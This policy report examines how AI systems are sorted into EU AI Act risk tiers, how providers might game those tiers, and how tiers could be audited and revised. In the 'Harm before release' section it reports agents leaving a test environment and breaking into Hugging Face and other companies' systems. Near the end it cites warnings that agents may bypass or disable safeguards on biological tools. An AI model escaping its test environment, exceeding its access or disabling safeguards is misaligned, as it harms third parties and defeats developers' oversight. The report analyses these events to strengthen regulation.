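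In the final classification, 25.4% of the start-ups were high-risk, well above the 5% to 15% of AI applications that the European Commission had predicted in 2021. The real gap is smaller, because the start-ups had about four uses each. If 7% of all uses were high-risk and spread at random, about a quarter of the start-ups would have at least one high-risk use. The reviewers also ignored the Article 6(3) exceptions, which would have moved some systems to a lower tier.

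In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked each of five AI ethics experts to classify two open-source systems under the EU AI Act. All five classified a tool that ranks CVs as high-risk. The other system outlines structures in medical scans and predicts body statistics from them. Three experts called it high-risk, one thought the Act banned it, and one couldn't tell, so only three of the ten pairs agreed. The researchers had chosen this system because its class was open to dispute, and the experts weren't lawyers, so the result can't show how common such disagreements are. But the experts had already seen a software tool's high-risk rating of the system, which should have made agreement easier.

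Software also makes classification errors. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a tool scored 0.87 out of 1 on banned uses and 0.85 on high-risk ones, but had trouble telling the two lowest classes apart. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) reports that a language model and human experts agreed on the class of 90% of 138 uses. The experts found too little information to classify the other 14, but the model classified them as low risk. This error is more worrying than the cautious classifications by the German study's models, because it gives uses lighter duties when information about them is missing.

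Engineers and managers will often classify the products they work on. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of a large industrial company an online questionnaire for classifying their own AI systems. Researchers watched 11 of them, and only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the questionnaire without help. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of those 21 named the question of whether product law requires an outside assessment, and the answer can decide whether a system is high-risk. The study measured confidence and difficulty, so it can't show how many people classified their systems correctly.

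Assessors seem to agree on clear cases and disagree on borderline ones, where a regulator most needs consistency. More worked examples would help, and the Commission's draft guidelines contain many. Schnitzer and colleagues report that employees opened examples and definitions more often than any other help. An authority could add to these examples by publishing its decisions on disputed products, so that a second company making a shift planner doesn't have to repeat the first one's argument.

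### When providers classify themselves

Providers can make honest mistakes in either direction, but they have a financial reason to prefer the lower tier. The appliedAI Institute for Europe cites an estimate that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year on compliance for one high-risk product. Median funding in the institute's sample was between €1.4 million and €2.4 million, depending on the risk class. Compliance could cost a typical start-up about a tenth to a fifth of the money it has raised.

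A provider can try to reach a lower tier in several ways:

- **Declare a narrower purpose.** The recitals of the European Union regulation leave it to the provider to determine whether a system is intended for safety. A company could describe a system that slows a machine near people as a way to save energy. The rule about dangerous failures should still catch it, but only if somebody examines what happens when it fails.
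- **Claim an exception.** A recruitment firm could describe software that scores applicants as preparatory work for a human decision.
- **Stay just under a threshold.** A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then improve the model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it.

The first method is the hardest to detect because it leaves less of a record. Article 49 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49) — High-risk AI systems*, requires a provider that relies on an exception to register the system, but a provider that claims its system never matched a listed use has nothing to register.

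### Checking the provider's answer

When providers do register a system, inspectors can read the documented reasons and compare the system with similar products. If two companies sell nearly identical CV software and only one claims an exception, at least one of them is probably wrong.

Random audits would show how common such errors are. By the rule of three, if an authority checked 300 randomly chosen exceptions and found every one justified, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all exceptions were wrong. It would also have to sample products that aren't in the register, for instance from public tenders and online shops.

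A regulator can check compute-based tiers by looking at how the reported totals are distributed. If many developers reported totals slightly below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and hardly any reported totals slightly above it, the regulator would have reason to inspect their hardware records. For tiers based on failure rates, a second tester could repeat the test that Levy and Perl propose and confirm or refute the certificate.

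Authorities can also fine a provider that misclassifies a system to escape the high-risk duties. The usual maximum under the AI Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000, far less than the estimated cost of compliance. The maximum fine is below even the lower cost estimate for small companies with a turnover of up to about €7.2 million. Such a company, if it cared only about money, might misclassify its system even if it expected inspectors to catch it. The power to order a product off the market is probably a stronger deterrent. Nobody knows yet how well these checks work, because the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027.

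### What should trigger a new classification

#### A modification

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For general-purpose models, the trigger, as described earlier, is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes this figure as indicative.

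The criterion applies only to companies other than the original provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original provider never creates a new model. This prevents arguments about whether each update is a new product, but the provider has to keep its risk assessment current for a model that may have changed a great deal since release. The compute threshold may also invite evasion, because two firms could each add 20% of the original compute, one after the other, and both stay below it unless the Commission counted their work together.

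#### A new use

A small change of purpose can affect a system's classification more than a large technical change. The appliedAI Institute for Europe says that software for planning staff shifts may be low-risk if it relies on predicted customer numbers, but could easily become high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees. A developer could make that change in a routine update, so the institute advises start-ups to treat classification as a continuing process. Customers can also change the use without telling the provider, as with the receptionist who used a letter-writing tool for triage. A scheme could require organisations to report such changes, though many wouldn't realise they had made one.

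#### New test results or an incident

New test results should be grounds for reviewing a model's tier even if the product hasn't changed. For example, a laboratory might show that a biological model's designs work better than its developer thought. New evidence can also justify a lower tier, and providers will have more reason to look for evidence that does.

The regulator should reconsider a tier when an incident shows that harm can be worse, or more likely, than it had assumed. Other incidents may only require the provider to fix the tool. If a high-risk triage tool misranks a patient, for example, the tier may still be right because the regulator expected that kind of harm when it set the tier.

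### An if-then scheme for biology

A regulator can choose some of these triggers in advance. The US National Academies proposed an "if-then" strategy for AI in biology in 2025, and Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026), in *From capability uplift to capability governance*, turned it into a table of examples. Each row links a development that people can observe to an evaluation and a response. These are four of the seven, in simpler words:

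| If this appears | Then find out | Then respond with |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent turns a broad biological goal into computing and laboratory work | Whether it only suggests steps, or can also order materials and control instruments | Human approval before it takes outside actions; tamper-evident logs |
| A model predicts the traits of many different microbes from their genes | Whether the predictions extend to harmful traits, such as how easily a germ spreads | Testing in an isolated environment; a review of benefits and risks before broad release |
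| A design tool makes working molecules unlike any known ones | Whether screening of DNA orders can detect them | Screening based on structure and function |
| AI greatly shortens the time from detecting a germ to having a possible treatment | Whether the result is reproducible and safe to use in an emergency | Emergency partnerships and secure computing arranged in advance |

The last row shows that a trigger can also speed up a beneficial use. Under this scheme, the regulator doesn't have to predict when a capability will arrive, and developers know roughly what will follow when it does.

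The main weakness is that the triggers have no numbers. Luhachack and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established validated thresholds, and they don't want each row to work as an automatic alarm. Assessors would still have to judge how well a model must predict traits before the second row applies, and the classification studies suggest they would disagree about borderline models.

The evaluation may also be impractical. Greenbaum (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biosecurity*, describes an "evaluation bottleneck", in which AI produces new biological sequences much faster than anyone can check them. Sometimes the only way to find out what a sequence does is to make it, which can be dangerous. A workable scheme would therefore need a temporary safeguard, such as limited access, that applies from when the trigger appears until the evaluation is finished.

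### Harm before release

Many duties assume a model becomes dangerous when people outside the company can use it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents were involved and about 700 joined the attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

Other companies have had similar incidents. Google announced in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

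#### Does the Act apply to models under test?

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts the incidents beyond the Act's reach, a dispute covered in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems were real. But that phrase presumably refers to tests that a developer means to run outside the laboratory, so it doesn't clearly cover an accidental escape.

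The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) offers another argument for applying the Act. An internal model that OpenAI didn't intend to release was mainly responsible, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. Providers have to report incidents that their models cause even indirectly, so Sol's involvement could require a report on the whole event, including the internal model's part. That reading seems reasonable, but it depends on the coincidence that Sol was also involved. If OpenAI had been testing only the internal model, it might have had no duty to report anything.

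#### What counts as a serious incident?

Even if the Act applies, the provider has to report only a "serious incident", which means one that leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

According to LawAI, the break-in could plausibly count only as harm to property, and the Act seems to mean physical property. The definition fits badly because legislators wrote it for AI systems and then used it for general-purpose models without adapting it.

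The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice fill the gap by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable. This suits the reporting duty's purpose of telling regulators about dangers they can't see for themselves, but neither document binds a court. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the Commission's AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. LawAI suggests that the legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference.

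The Commission may soon have to take a position. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission's inquiries as the first test of how it enforces the rules. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing replies from the two companies by 6 December. Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

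#### Reporting events instead of damage

California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. LawAI recommends a list of events that developers must report whether or not harm follows, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself. LawAI would also apply this duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, while SB 53 currently covers only those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Public data doesn't show whether OpenAI's internal model was that large.

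Observable events would make better triggers for reporting than a company's own estimate of whether catastrophic risk has increased, though they would also produce more reports, many of them about minor failures. LawAI suggests that the EU reward companies that report, possibly by protecting them from sanctions, as in aviation. This protection should probably not cover the carelessness that caused the incident, or companies could escape responsibility just by reporting promptly.

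### Low-risk parts, high-risk combination

A regulator that grades components separately can miss a danger that appears only when someone connects them. Suppose the laboratory in use (d) has a general-purpose AI agent, a protein design tool and a robot that carries out experiments. The agent can plan but can't make anything, the tool needs an expert user, and the robot only follows instructions. Each might reasonably be in a low tier. Connected, they could let a person with little training turn a stated goal into a physical substance.

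The Frontier Model Forum concluded in its July 2026 brief that agents and biological tools together may create risks that tests of either one alone would miss. An agent can choose a suitable tool, prepare the input and explain the output, so the user needs less expertise. Early tests by RAND indicate that agents can already do some of this. Agents may also let skilled users combine tools into designs that would otherwise be impractical.

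Agents can also undermine the reasons for putting a tool in a low tier. The Frontier Model Forum warns that they might rebuild a restricted tool from published papers, or restore abilities that a developer removed from a tool by filtering its training data. It also cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into biological tools. An assessor who assumed that a person would operate the tool could therefore have put it in too low a tier.

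The brief recommends testing agents and tools together, and spreading safeguards across the model, the software that runs the agent, the tools and the infrastructure. Riskier work could require extra authorisation, logs and human review. Developers should also monitor what an agent does across many steps, since each request may look harmless on its own. The brief draws mainly on expert opinion and doesn't estimate how likely any of these harms are, so it supports looking for dangerous combinations but gives no basis for assigning them to a tier.

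Testing every combination isn't feasible. The 57 tools scored for the Global Risk Index alone make 1,596 pairs and 29,260 groups of three, not counting combinations with agents or robots. Grading the connections makes more sense. Luhachack and colleagues suggest that an agent without tools may need only ordinary guidance on responsible use, while one that can order DNA or run a laboratory may need formal controls. Greenbaum describes a related proposal to grade automated laboratories by what they could produce if someone took control of them, rather than by what they currently handle. That would put some harmless laboratories in a high tier because their equipment is versatile, but a regulator can inspect a laboratory far more easily than it can track every piece of software that might connect to one.

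### Ways to amend the tiers

Moving one product to another tier doesn't help if the tier's definition is out of date. Passing a new law is the most secure way to change a definition, but also the slowest. The EU needed one in 2026 to ban AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images, because the Commission can't add bans by itself. A new law gives companies certainty, but waiting for it can be expensive. The same law postponed the high-risk duties, and the EU published it on 24 July, nine days before many of them were due to start. Negotiators had reached a provisional deal in May, but until July a cautious company still had to prepare for the original date.

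Delegated acts are a faster way for the Commission to add a use to Annex III or change the 10²⁵ threshold. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Commission has to assess the risks itself when it updates the annex. Companies face the risk that a product launched in a low tier will move to a high one a year later. A transition period reduces this risk but leaves people exposed to harm while it lasts. The FRONTIER Act would protect companies more firmly, since its thresholds could only go up.

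Guidelines are even easier to change. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes that the Commission may revise its approach to modified models as technology and markets develop. A company that relies on the one-third criterion runs the risk that the Commission could change the figure or a court could reject it.

With scheduled reviews, companies know when the rules might change but not how, so some may put off an investment until a review is over. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider once a year whether the list of bans and Annex III need changes. A yearly review is also slow for AI, given how quickly models beat the British institute's test networks.

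An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, because the tier disappears unless they renew it. This suits compute thresholds, which become less accurate as training methods improve. It is riskier for a ban or a biosecurity rule, because a delay in parliament could end the protection without anyone deciding it was unnecessary. Companies might also postpone compliance, hoping the rule will lapse. A legislature can avoid a gap in protection by keeping the old threshold in force until it agrees on a new one, but then it has much less reason to hurry.
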